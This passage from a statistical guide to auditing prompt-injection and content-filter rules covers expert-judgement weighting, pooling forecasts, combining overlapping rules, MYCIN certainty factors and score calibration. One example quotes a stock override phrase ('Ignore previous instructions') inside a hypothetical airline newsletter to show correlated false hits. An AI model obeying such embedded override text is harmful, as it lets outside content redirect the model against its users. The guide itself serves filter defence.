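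Early advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts have a day for the exercise. Fifteen seeds with 100 labelled hits each require 1,500 labels. An auditor who has already audited 15 rules has these labels. Otherwise, it is usually better to label hits from the rules in question and use the classical model only for rules that are too new or fire too rarely to measure.

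### How well the weights work

The published tests used answers to seed questions that analysts had collected from panels of specialists in fields such as volcanic hazards, public health and ice sheets, and none of the tests involved filter rules.

The easiest test is within sample, using the same seed questions to set the weights and judge the result. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. Performance weights did better in all but one, measured by the combination's calibration score times its information score. This is expected, because the model sets the cut-off to maximise that product.

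Cross-validation is a harder test because it calculates the weights from some seeds and tests them on others. With ten seeds, the researcher calculates weights from eight, scores the combination on the other two, repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the two, and averages the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about one in five million.

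The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges. Out of sample, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, so performance weighting lowered calibration somewhat, but the increase in information more than compensated. Both scores are close to the 0.5 or so that a perfectly calibrated source would average, but a test on two or three seed questions can hardly detect overconfidence. In simulations in Cooke's *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), an expert whose 90% ranges contained only 80% of the answers still averaged 0.41 on five seed questions. The performance-weighted ranges could therefore still be somewhat too narrow, even with a score of 0.43.

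The advantage of performance weights doesn't seem to come only from testing them with the model's own scores. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier exhaustive test on 62 studies that also measured how close the combined estimates were to the truth. The performance-weighted 50% value was closer than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred seeds many times, so the huge number adds little certainty.

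Performance weights have a larger advantage over equal weights when at least one expert is well calibrated. In the 49 studies, the out-of-sample product with performance weights was on average 2.1 times the product with equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was below.

### Clemen's two objections

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen first asked whether performance weights would still beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies. If there were no difference between the methods, performance weights would win at least 9 about 21% of the time.

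Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight to the experts who did badly on the removed seed and then tests the combined forecast on that seed. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert's forecasts give the remaining tosses four times the probability that the second's do, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, but the removed toss was tails. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual results a probability about 87 times lower than the 50% forecast does.

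The bias is real, but the weights can also be unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert had 77% of the weight with all 23 seed questions. Removing a single question could change that to anything from 41% to 100%. The results also depend on how the questions are split. Performance weights win 26 times out of 33 with Colson and Cooke's preferred split, which uses 80% of the questions to set the weights, and 23 times out of 33 when averaged over splits of every size.

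Filter auditors can run a better test than either side had, because they can measure a new rule's precision once people have labelled enough of its hits. No one can yet check specialists' forecasts of ice loss in 2100.

Clemen also objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so experts may gain by misstating their beliefs. For example, an engineer answering ten seed questions might be sure that all ten answers fall within the stated ranges, five above the middle estimates and five below. The engineer would expect a score of 0.55, but could raise it to 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low.

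Defenders reply that the cut-off makes the weights proper in the long run, so that with enough seeds experts do best by reporting what they believe. They also reject adding up a proper score, such as the Brier score, over the seeds, for the reasons Nane and Cooke gave with their two rain forecasters. The long-run guarantee doesn't help much with ten seeds, but few engineers would know how to manipulate the weights this way, and fewer would bother if the weights affect only a number in a filter. The risk is greater if managers use the scores to judge people, so the auditor should keep the scores out of performance reviews.

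### Too few seeds, and mistakes that everyone makes

A short test often fails to identify a bad judge. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges catch only 60% of the answers:

| | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this expert scores below 0.05 | 36% | 54% |
| Chance that this expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one | 24% | 14% |

It takes about 20 seed questions to tell this expert from a good one, by Cooke's rule of thumb. Even 50 can't reliably separate a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time.

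In the method's defence, real experts often differ by much more than this. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst one's. Ten seed questions are enough to identify someone like Ben, whose ranges missed six answers, but not to tell whether Ana deserves more weight than Chloe.

Another objection to weighting experts comes from Nane and Cooke's ice-sheet study, where mistakes depended far more on the question than on the expert. If all the experts misjudge the same questions, there may seem little reason to prefer one to another.

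Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are only noise. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly swapping the experts' answers to each question. This doesn't change how hard the questions are, but it breaks any link between one expert's answers to different questions. If experts didn't really differ, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the scrambled panels' scores in about two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that there may be no real differences between the experts in about a fifth of the studies.

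The two findings are compatible. An overconfident expert who misses as often on one side as on the other has the same average position as a well-calibrated expert, so the calibration score can distinguish them but a comparison of average positions can't. But weighting the experts can't correct a mistake they all make, such as forgetting that customers paste in gate-change emails.

### Seeds from one traffic log

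The calibration score assumes that seeds are independent, but seeds from one source often aren't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines seeds that share a cause. If that cause behaves unexpectedly, many answers land in the same interval, and a well-calibrated expert gets a very poor score because of one surprise.

In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seed questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected 14% of them when there were 10 questions, 25% when there were 20, and 68% when there were 100, the highest rate in the simulations. More questions make the problem worse because the formula counts each one as independent evidence.

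Calleo also estimated how many independent seeds the related ones were worth in three published studies:

| Study | Seeds | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 |

In the first study, eight of the seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region, so a worldwide rise would have affected them all. The estimates are rough, and under other reasonable assumptions the seeds in these studies were equivalent to between about 8 and 15 independent ones.

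Seeds from one month of one help desk have the same weakness. An airline might send its customers a newsletter in March with the sentence "You are now a Gold member. Ignore previous instructions about luggage." If thousands of customers pasted it into their messages, several rules would make far more false hits than usual. An engineer whose ranges were sensible for a normal month might then find that 4 of 10 answers are below the 5% value, 3 are in each of the middle intervals and none is in the top interval. The calibration score would be 0.008, although the engineer missed only the newsletter, which nobody could have known about.

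A change in the number of attacks would shift the precision of every rule at once, because they all depend on the same base rate. A labelling team that read the definition of an attack unusually strictly would have the same effect. Two patterns that match mostly the same text count as little more than one seed question.

The best remedy for correlated seed questions is to spread them over different months, products, labelling teams and kinds of rule. Adding more seeds from a single month, such as March, soon stops helping. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds.

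If the auditor has to use related seeds, a simple correction is to replace *n* in the statistic 2*nD* with the equivalent number of independent seeds. Counting the ten seeds from March as six, for example, raises the engineer's score from 0.008 to 0.07. The equivalent number is hard to choose. Calleo estimates it from the pattern of the experts' errors, but a single set of answers isn't enough to fully separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. A small team can instead calculate the score with several plausible numbers and check whether any decision changes.

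The correction makes the score a sounder test but doesn't necessarily improve the weights. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seeds, the corrected weights predicted new answers about as well as the uncorrected ones, or slightly worse. The cut-off mattered more. Without it, performance weights reduced the prediction error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which left nearly all the weight with one or two experts, the gain was small or absent. Although the experts were simulated, the result is a reason for an auditor to leave out the optimised cut-off and give up the long-run guarantee of honesty that comes with it.

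### Panels of language models

An auditor who asks several language models for estimates could weight the models in the same way. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried a simplified version on multiple-choice exam questions, using a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. A model's weight in a subject was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. They call this "Cooke-style" weighting, but it is a logarithmic score and uses neither the p-value nor the information score.

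Here is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, the harder of their two tests:

| Panel | Equal weights | Seed-based weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

On the easier test, the three strong models scored 93.9% with equal weights and 94.0% with seed-based weights. Weighting helped more when the models differed in quality, but in the mixed panel, using the best model alone would have worked just as well.

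The gains were largest when some panel members were unreliable. Zheng and Zhang tested a panel of three real models and five artificial experts, some of which were confidently wrong about economics but reliable otherwise. Accuracy in economics was 67% with equal weights, 85% when each expert had one weight for all subjects, and 89% when each had a separate weight for each subject. But separate weights need more seed questions. In the panel of seven models, accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

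For filter rules, the equivalent of a subject might be a type of rule. A model could be good at predicting false hits for phone-number patterns and poor at predicting them for prompt injection. It is unknown whether the weights would help with filter rules, because estimating a rule's precision in particular traffic is very different from choosing an exam answer. Seeds for models need more secrecy than seeds for people because a model may have seen a published benchmark in training, so labelled hits from a private log are safer.

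### When to use equal weights

Weighting experts equally is a reasonable choice. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the equally weighted combination had a calibration score below 0.05 only once, although most individual experts score below that level. Averaging several people's probabilities therefore removes much of the overconfidence, even without performance-based weights.

Equal weights are usually better for a small team, because weighting engineers by their test scores brings a modest gain at a serious risk. Suppose the team has three engineers and eight labelled rules, all from one log. If those eight rules are worth about five independent ones, a severely overconfident engineer has roughly a one-in-four chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague, and would then probably get most of the weight.

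Equal weights are also better if every expert does badly on the seed questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend them in that case. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts whom Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001, and the model gave 98% of the weight to the least badly calibrated one. It would make more sense for a filter team to find out why everyone was wrong, or to wait for labelled hits.

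Performance weights are worth trying once there are about 15 varied seeds, at least four or five people, and at least one person who scores well above 0.05 while others score far below it. The auditor should then repeat the calculation, leaving out one seed at a time. This shows how much the weights depend on a single question, though it is a poor way to compare weighting methods. If one engineer's share drops from 77% to 41% when a seed is left out, equal weights are safer.

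The seed questions are useful even if the team doesn't use them to weight experts. An engineer who sees that six out of ten correct answers fell outside their stated ranges has good reason to widen the next ones. The auditor can record both the weighted and the equally weighted estimate for every new rule. Once 20 or so of those rules have a measured precision, the team can see which estimate was usually closer to it on its own rules and traffic.

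## Combining several judgements or several rules

If two engineers both estimate a rule's precision at 35%, the combined estimate should usually stay near 35%, because they are answering the same question. Two rules that fire on the same message are separate evidence, so together they can make an attack far more likely than either does alone. Using a formula meant for one problem on the other can give absurd results. For example, averaging rules with precisions of 23% and 9% gives 16%, which is below the first rule's 23% and so treats the second hit as evidence that the message is harmless.

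### Averaging several people's probabilities

The simplest way to pool judgements is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If one engineer says 0.9 and another says 0.5, their odds are 9 and 1, and their log-odds are 2.20 and 0. The average of the log-odds is 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75.

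| Judgements | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to answers closer to 0 or 1, and a single answer of 0 makes the combined probability 0. An auditor who uses this method should therefore refuse answers of exactly 0 or 1.

Averaging the engineers' probabilities gives a Brier score that is lower than their average Brier score by the variance of their answers, whether or not the hit is real. For example, answers of 0.9 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.04. If the hit is real, the engineers' Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the score for 0.70 is 0.09. If the hit is false, the engineers' average is 0.53 and the score for 0.70 is 0.49. The averaged probability can still score worse than the better engineer's,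 but the auditor seldom knows in advance which engineer that is.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, points out that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. This can happen if engineers divide hits into attacks, quoted attacks and ordinary messages, but not if they only classify each hit as real or false.

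### Pushing an average away from the middle

An average can be too cautious even if every contributor is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average that gives positive weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated.

For example, suppose that half of a filter's hits are real and that two reviewers judge each hit from unrelated evidence, one from the message and the other from the account's history. Each reviewer gives a probability of either 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both give 80%, their average is also 80%, but 94% of these hits are real, because each reviewer's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1.

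Forecasters therefore often push the average closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. A common formula raises the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.78.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) adds that random errors pull averages towards one half, because the scale ends at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 0.98 can err much further downwards than upwards. The median doesn't have this problem.

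The evidence for pushing averaged probabilities towards 0 or 1 comes mostly from forecasts of world events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged the log-odds of forecasts by more than 1,300 experts and fitted one number for the size of the push. According to the summary in *Aggregating forecasts*, this method had better Brier scores than the mean, the median and some more elaborate formulas, even though its statistical assumptions didn't fit the real data. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) also cite a study by Mellers and colleagues in which pushing improved averaged forecasts of international events. The essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the size of the push is one more number to choose.

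*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that how far to push a combined estimate depends on how much evidence people share. Its simplest model, illustrated with loan defaults, works equally well for filter rules. Suppose two engineers each remember two hits of a rule, and both initially considered every precision from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *x* real hits out of *n*, the right estimate of the rule's precision is (*x* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so an engineer who has seen two real hits and no false ones says 75%.

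| Hits that the engineers have seen between them | Their estimates | Average | Right estimate from all the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different hits, all real | 75%, 75% | 75% | 83% |
| Three hits, one of them seen by both, all real | 75%, 75% | 75% | 80% |
| The same two hits, both real | 75%, 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Three hits, one of them seen by both; the second engineer's own hit was false | 75%, 50% | 62.5% | 60% |

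In the last row, pushing the average upwards would make it worse, because the shared hit was real and the average already counts it twice. If the engineers can say which hits they remember, they should put them in one list and count them instead of using a pooling formula.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that estimates should be pushed away from the probability everyone assigned before seeing any evidence, which may be far from one half. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% one. Suppose a team's rules are typically right 10% of the time, and the engineers' average for a new rule is 35%. With a power of 1.5, pushing away from one half lowers the estimate to 28%, while pushing away from 10% raises it to 54%.

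Overconfidence is a more basic problem. If two engineers both say 0.85 for a rule that is right 35% of the time, the same power raises their estimate to 0.93. Pushing the estimate also helps less after a good discussion. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner's finding that it did little for teams of superforecasters, the top performers in a forecasting tournament, because teammates already shared their information. Engineers who have read each other's reasons are in a similar position.

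The possible gain over the plain average is small in any case. Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three algorithms' predictions of defaults on about a million home loans and of defects in 73,000 used cars. Their best formula gave more extreme probabilities than the plain average in about 80% of cases and less extreme ones in the rest. It reduced the logarithmic penalty by about 1%, from 0.2347 to 0.2327 for the loans and from 0.2966 to 0.2925 for the cars. A team with 20 measured rules couldn't estimate such a small correction, so it should use the plain average of probabilities.

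### The dispute over averaging ranges

When two engineers each give a range as well as a best guess, one way to combine their answers is to average the probabilities, as the classical model does. A shortcut is to average the values instead, taking the mean of their 5% values, and likewise for their 50% and 95% values.

Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends of experts' ranges a "rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and the other gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps with neither. Averaging the probabilities instead produces a result that spans 0 to 11.

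Filter teams could easily face the same situation. Suppose one engineer expects 5 to 15 of the next 100 hits to be real and another expects 70 to 90. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 37.5 to 52.5. If both engineers' beliefs follow bell curves, the standard deviation is about 35 hits when the auditor averages the probabilities, but less than 5 when the auditor averages the values. The second figure does not depend on how far apart the engineers are, so it would be the same if their ranges had the same midpoint.

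*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), an earlier paper led by Lichtendahl, argues for the shortcut of averaging quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. This helps when averaging probabilities makes the forecast too vague, as it can when calibrated experts disagree. The paper supports its argument with professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

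Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested the methods on 49 panels of specialists, using seed questions:

| Method | Panels with a calibration score below 0.05 | Panels below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the values | 28 | 15 |
| Average the probabilities, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Average the probabilities, performance weights | 3 | 1 |

Averaging the experts' values also made the combined best guesses less accurate. In Cooke and colleagues' analysis, the average of the experts' 50% values was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the 50% value of the equally weighted distribution. On the earlier question about Salmonella in ground beef, the average of the experts' 50% values was 533, while the 50% value of the combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

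The two sides tested different people. Economic forecasters mostly study the same published data, so their ranges probably overlap much more than those of specialists on an unfamiliar question. Engineers judging a new rule are more like the specialists, so averaging their probabilities is the safer choice. If they have divided 100% among fixed intervals, the auditor only has to average the percentages in each interval. If the ranges don't overlap at all, the auditor should first ask why, because the engineers may have different definitions of a real hit, which averaging can't fix.

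Single best guesses can be even less reliable. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke reports that experts' point forecasts contain enormous errors so often that their average may never converge. Adding more experts then makes the average worse. When the experts give probability distributions instead, larger and more varied panels do better.

One enormously wrong count can distort an average. If four engineers expect 10, 20, 30 and 10,000 false hits a month, their average is 2,515. A precision lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be wrong by nearly as much. Each engineer should therefore convert their own counts into a precision before anyone combines the answers.

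### Two rules on one message

A rule's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false positive rate, the same ratio used in the first section to update the odds of an attack. If two rules fire independently among attacks and also among harmless messages, the likelihood ratio when both fire is the product of their individual ratios.

The earlier invented rule has a ratio of 300 and a precision of 23% when one message in 1,000 is an attack. A second rule with a ratio of 100 would have a precision of 9%. If the two are independent in this sense, a match on both multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 30,000, which gives a 97% chance of an attack.

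The counts show how much depends on independence. Suppose the second rule catches 40% of attacks and fires on 0.4% of harmless messages. In a million messages:

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule fires | 300 | 999 | 23% |
| Second rule fires | 400 | 3,996 | 9% |
| Both fire, if independent | 120 | 4 | 97% |
| Both fire, if the second fires whenever the first does | 300 | 999 | 23% |

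A second rule firing can lower the probability that a message is an attack. Real attackers might use one stock phrase, while articles about prompt injection quote several. If two rules both fired on 30 attacks and 500 articles, about 6% of those messages would be attacks.

The usual shortcuts for combining scores ignore all of this:

| Method | Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 | Precisions of 23% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
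| Add them | 1.6 | 32% |
| Take the larger | 0.9 | 23% |
| Chance that at least one is right | 0.97 | 30% |

The last method multiplies the chances that each rule is wrong, 0.1 and 0.3, and subtracts the result from 1. This makes sense if the rules look for different things. If one rule finds a possible card number and another finds a possible phone number, and their errors are unrelated, 0.97 is the chance that the message contains at least one of the two. But if both rules look for an attack and the message is harmless, they are wrong together, so multiplying their chances of error is a mistake.

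Taking the larger value is right when the second hit adds no information, as in the overlapping case above. It is the best of the three shortcuts for rules that match similar phrases, but it badly underrates the combined evidence from independent rules.

Adding does work for the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which here are 5.7 and 4.6. Adding them to the starting log-odds of −6.9 gives 3.4, which corresponds to odds of 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. The philosopher Charles Peirce described this way of adding evidence in 1878.

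### MYCIN's certainty factors

Designers of medical software met the same problem fifty years ago. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose meningitis and blood infections. Its rules came from medical experts who used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so its developers gave most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in a diagnosis. If two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

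*a* + *b* − *a* × *b*

This is the "at least one is right" formula in another form, and it also turns 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.97.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) reports that several moderate rules quickly produced near-certainty in MYCIN. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the total to about 0.999. In the original version, a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then cut the total to 0.199, just below the 0.2 cut-off at which MYCIN dropped a hypothesis. The developers changed the formula so that the result in this case was 0.99.

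Splitting a rule could also change the total. If A, B and C each suggest a diagnosis, three separate rules with factors of 0.5 give 0.875 when all three are present, while an expert might have given 0.5 to a single rule for "A, B or C". The same thing happens when an engineer splits one pattern with three alternative phrases into three patterns in a filter that adds up evidence.

The factors also mixed probability with the harm an error would cause. A rule about infected burns gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, to make sure MYCIN considered it. The leaked-password rule in the first section had the same problem.

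Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors follows exactly from Bayes' rule if a positive factor equals 1 − 1/*L*, where *L* is the likelihood ratio. A factor of 0.9 then means a ratio of 10, and one of 0.7 means a ratio of 3.3. Multiplying the ratios gives 33, which corresponds to a combined factor of 0.97.

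A certainty factor of 0.9 does not mean a precision of 90%. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a rule with a ratio of 10 is right in about 1% of its hits, and even the combined factor of 0.97 corresponds to only a 3% chance of an attack. The same confusion occurred in MYCIN. Heckerman notes that its developers obtained the factors from experts as if they were roughly the probability of the diagnosis given the evidence, but the program combined them as changes in belief.

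Treating the numbers as changes in belief also required the independence described above, which Heckerman considered "rarely true in practical applications". His later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died after the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports are strong evidence only if they don't all come from the same source, but MYCIN's formula combines them the same way in both cases.

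The overview also suggests asking experts how often a disease causes a symptom rather than how often the symptom indicates the disease. Doctors find the first figure easier to judge, and it doesn't change when the disease becomes rarer. For a filter, experts would estimate what share of attacks a rule will catch and what share of harmless messages it will match. Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio that the team can reuse when the base rate changes, provided that the kinds of attack and harmless message stay the same.

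Despite all this, MYCIN did as well as human specialists, and changing its certainty factors made little difference to its performance. One reason, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis*, was that the program "plays it safe" by treating every organism with a factor above 0.2. Filters that use scores only as on-off switches are similarly insensitive to changes in them. But a filter that blocked every message with even a small chance of being an attack would stop many harmless ones, so MYCIN's success offers little reassurance to an operator who needs accurate scores.

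### Measuring overlap from the log

To find out how rules overlap, the auditor needs a log of every rule that fired on each message. Many filters record only the highest-scoring rule, so the auditor may have to rerun the rules on saved messages.

The auditor should first calculate the percentage of flagged messages that triggered more than one rule. If it is 3%, the method of combining rules hardly matters, and the filter can use the precision of whichever rule fired. If it is 40%, the auditor should list the pairs that fire together most often. A filter with 75 patterns has 2,775 possible pairs, but most will probably never occur.

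Even unlabelled counts can rule out independence. Suppose the two rules above fire together on 400 messages in a million. If they were independent, that number would be about 124. The first rule catches only 300 attacks, so at least 100 of the 400 messages must be harmless, and the pair's precision can't exceed 75%.

The auditor can treat the pair as a single rule and measure its precision by labelling a random sample of the messages on which both rules fired. If 21 of 60 sampled messages are attacks, the estimated precision is 35%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 48%. The filter can then use 0.35 whenever both rules fire, without assuming anything about whether the rules are independent.

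The same sample shows how much the second hit adds. If 35% of the 400 messages flagged by both rules are attacks, the second rule fires on 140 of the 300 attacks that the first rule catches (47%) and on 260 of its 999 false hits (26%). The second rule's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.8 among the first rule's hits, compared with 100 across all traffic.

The overlap should be measured again when the traffic changes. A newsletter or an automatic footer that matches two patterns can make them fire together thousands of times, even if they had not overlapped before.

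### Fitting weights instead

Measuring pairs becomes impractical when rules fire together in many combinations. With enough labelled messages, the auditor can instead fit a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of an attack as a constant plus a weight for each rule that fired. This resembles adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, but the fitting adjusts the weights for overlap. If two rules always fire together and their joint ratio is 300, their weights should add up to about 5.7, the natural logarithm of 300, whereas adding the logarithm for each rule would give 11.4.

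A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each weight, so twelve rules would need about 120 attacks and at least as many harmless messages. A team with fewer labels can merge rules that match nearly the same messages, or use a penalty that discourages large weights. If two rules together mean something that their separate weights can't express, as with the security articles, the regression also needs a weight for the pair. The auditor should compare the fitted model with the simple "take the larger" method on messages that weren't used for fitting.

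If there are hardly any labels, a labelling model is another option. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. Each rule can vote for one answer, vote for the other, or abstain.

A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose three rules vote "attack" or "harmless" on every message, make independent errors, and are equally accurate on both kinds of message. Rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. If the rules' accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, then for rules 1 and 2

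2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

and the same holds for the other pairs. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time, assuming that it is right more often than wrong. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. Nobody has labelled a single message.

The method fails badly if rules duplicate each other. Ratner and colleagues give an example of ten rules, in which five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five duplicates are right 100% of the time and the good rules only 50%. Snorkel therefore searches for correlated rules first, which took 15 seconds for 100 rules and 10,000 items. Its users often wrote correlated rules,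 such as ones that checked for similar regular expressions.

On five real datasets, weighting the rules by their estimated accuracy improved the labels by 0.1 to 7 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Items in these datasets received only 1.2 to 2.3 votes on average. When few items get conflicting votes, the weights can rarely change the result. Ratner and colleagues recommend a majority vote if the expected gain is small.

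Filter rules don't fit this method well, because they usually vote "attack" or abstain and so never disagree. A team that wants to use Snorkel would have to write rules that vote "harmless", such as one that recognises the airline's own gate-change emails. The team would still need a small set of labelled messages for testing, as Snorkel's users do. If enough of those messages trigger two rules at once, measuring the precision of the most common pairs is simpler than using Snorkel and easier to check.

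## Correcting the scores and choosing when to block

When the first labelled hits of a rule arrive, the auditor needs a way to combine them with the engineer's judgement. A simple way is to treat the engineer's score as if it came from some number of imaginary hits, and then add the real ones:

updated score = (score × imaginary hits + hits found to be real) / (imaginary hits + labelled hits)

Suppose an engineer's score of 0.9 is treated as 10 imaginary hits, 9 of them correct. If 3 of the rule's first 10 labelled hits are correct, the total is 12 out of 20, and the new score is 0.60. Now suppose another rule has a score of 0.85, also treated as 10 hits, and 50 of its 200 labelled hits are correct. The total is 58.5 out of 210, and the new score is 0.28. With this many labelled hits, the engineer's score has little effect, since the labelled hits alone give 0.25.

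### How many hits a judgement is worth

The number of imaginary hits should depend on how accurate the author's earlier scores were. For each earlier rule with a well-measured precision, take the difference between score and precision, square it, and average the squares. The square root of that average is the author's typical error *e*. For a new score *s*,

imaginary hits = *s*(1 − *s*) / *e*² − 1

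This comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For a score of 0.8 it gives:

| Author's typical error | Imaginary hits |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 |
| 20 points | 3 |
| 30 points | 1 |
| 40 points | 0 |

Most hand-assigned scores should therefore count as very few imaginary hits. Counting a score of 0.9 as 10 hits assumes that its author is typically within about 9 points of the truth. The scores in the four-rule audit were off by 30, 60, 50 and 0 points, a typical error of 42 points, so a new score from those engineers should count as no hits.

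The formula assumes that the author's errors go in both directions. If the scores are nearly always too high, the auditor can start from the average precision of the author's earlier rules instead. In the four-rule audit that average is 0.5, but the precisions vary so much that it should count for only about as much as one hit. With that starting point, a rule with 3 real cases in 10 hits gets a score of 0.32 instead of 0.60.

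Four rules are too few to estimate an engineer's typical error well, so a small team should pool the records of all its engineers. The auditor should also leave out rules with only a few labelled hits. A precision measured on 20 hits can easily be 10 points off by chance, which would make the author's scores look less accurate than they are.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a plain table

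Counting hits corrects one rule's score at a time, but two standard methods correct all the scores at once by fitting a curve that maps each old score to a new one.

Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *b*

Here *s* is the old score, *p* is the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are the values that make the labelled outcomes most likely. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the auditor has to lower it slightly before fitting.

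Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower precision. It starts from the observed precision at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose precisions are in the wrong order. For example, if rules scored 0.70 were right in 35 of 100 hits and rules scored 0.85 were right in 50 of 200, it would give both a precision of 85/300, or about 28%.

| Method | What it assumes | Labelled hits needed |
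|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | The errors follow one smooth curve | About 20 real and 20 false, spread over several scores |
| Isotonic regression | The scores rank the rules correctly | Often about 1,000 if scores are continuous |
| Table of observed rates | Only that new hits resemble the labelled ones | About 60 to 100 for each rule |

For the four-rule audit, Platt scaling gives *a* = 1.69 and *b* = −3.52:

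| Rule | Old score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
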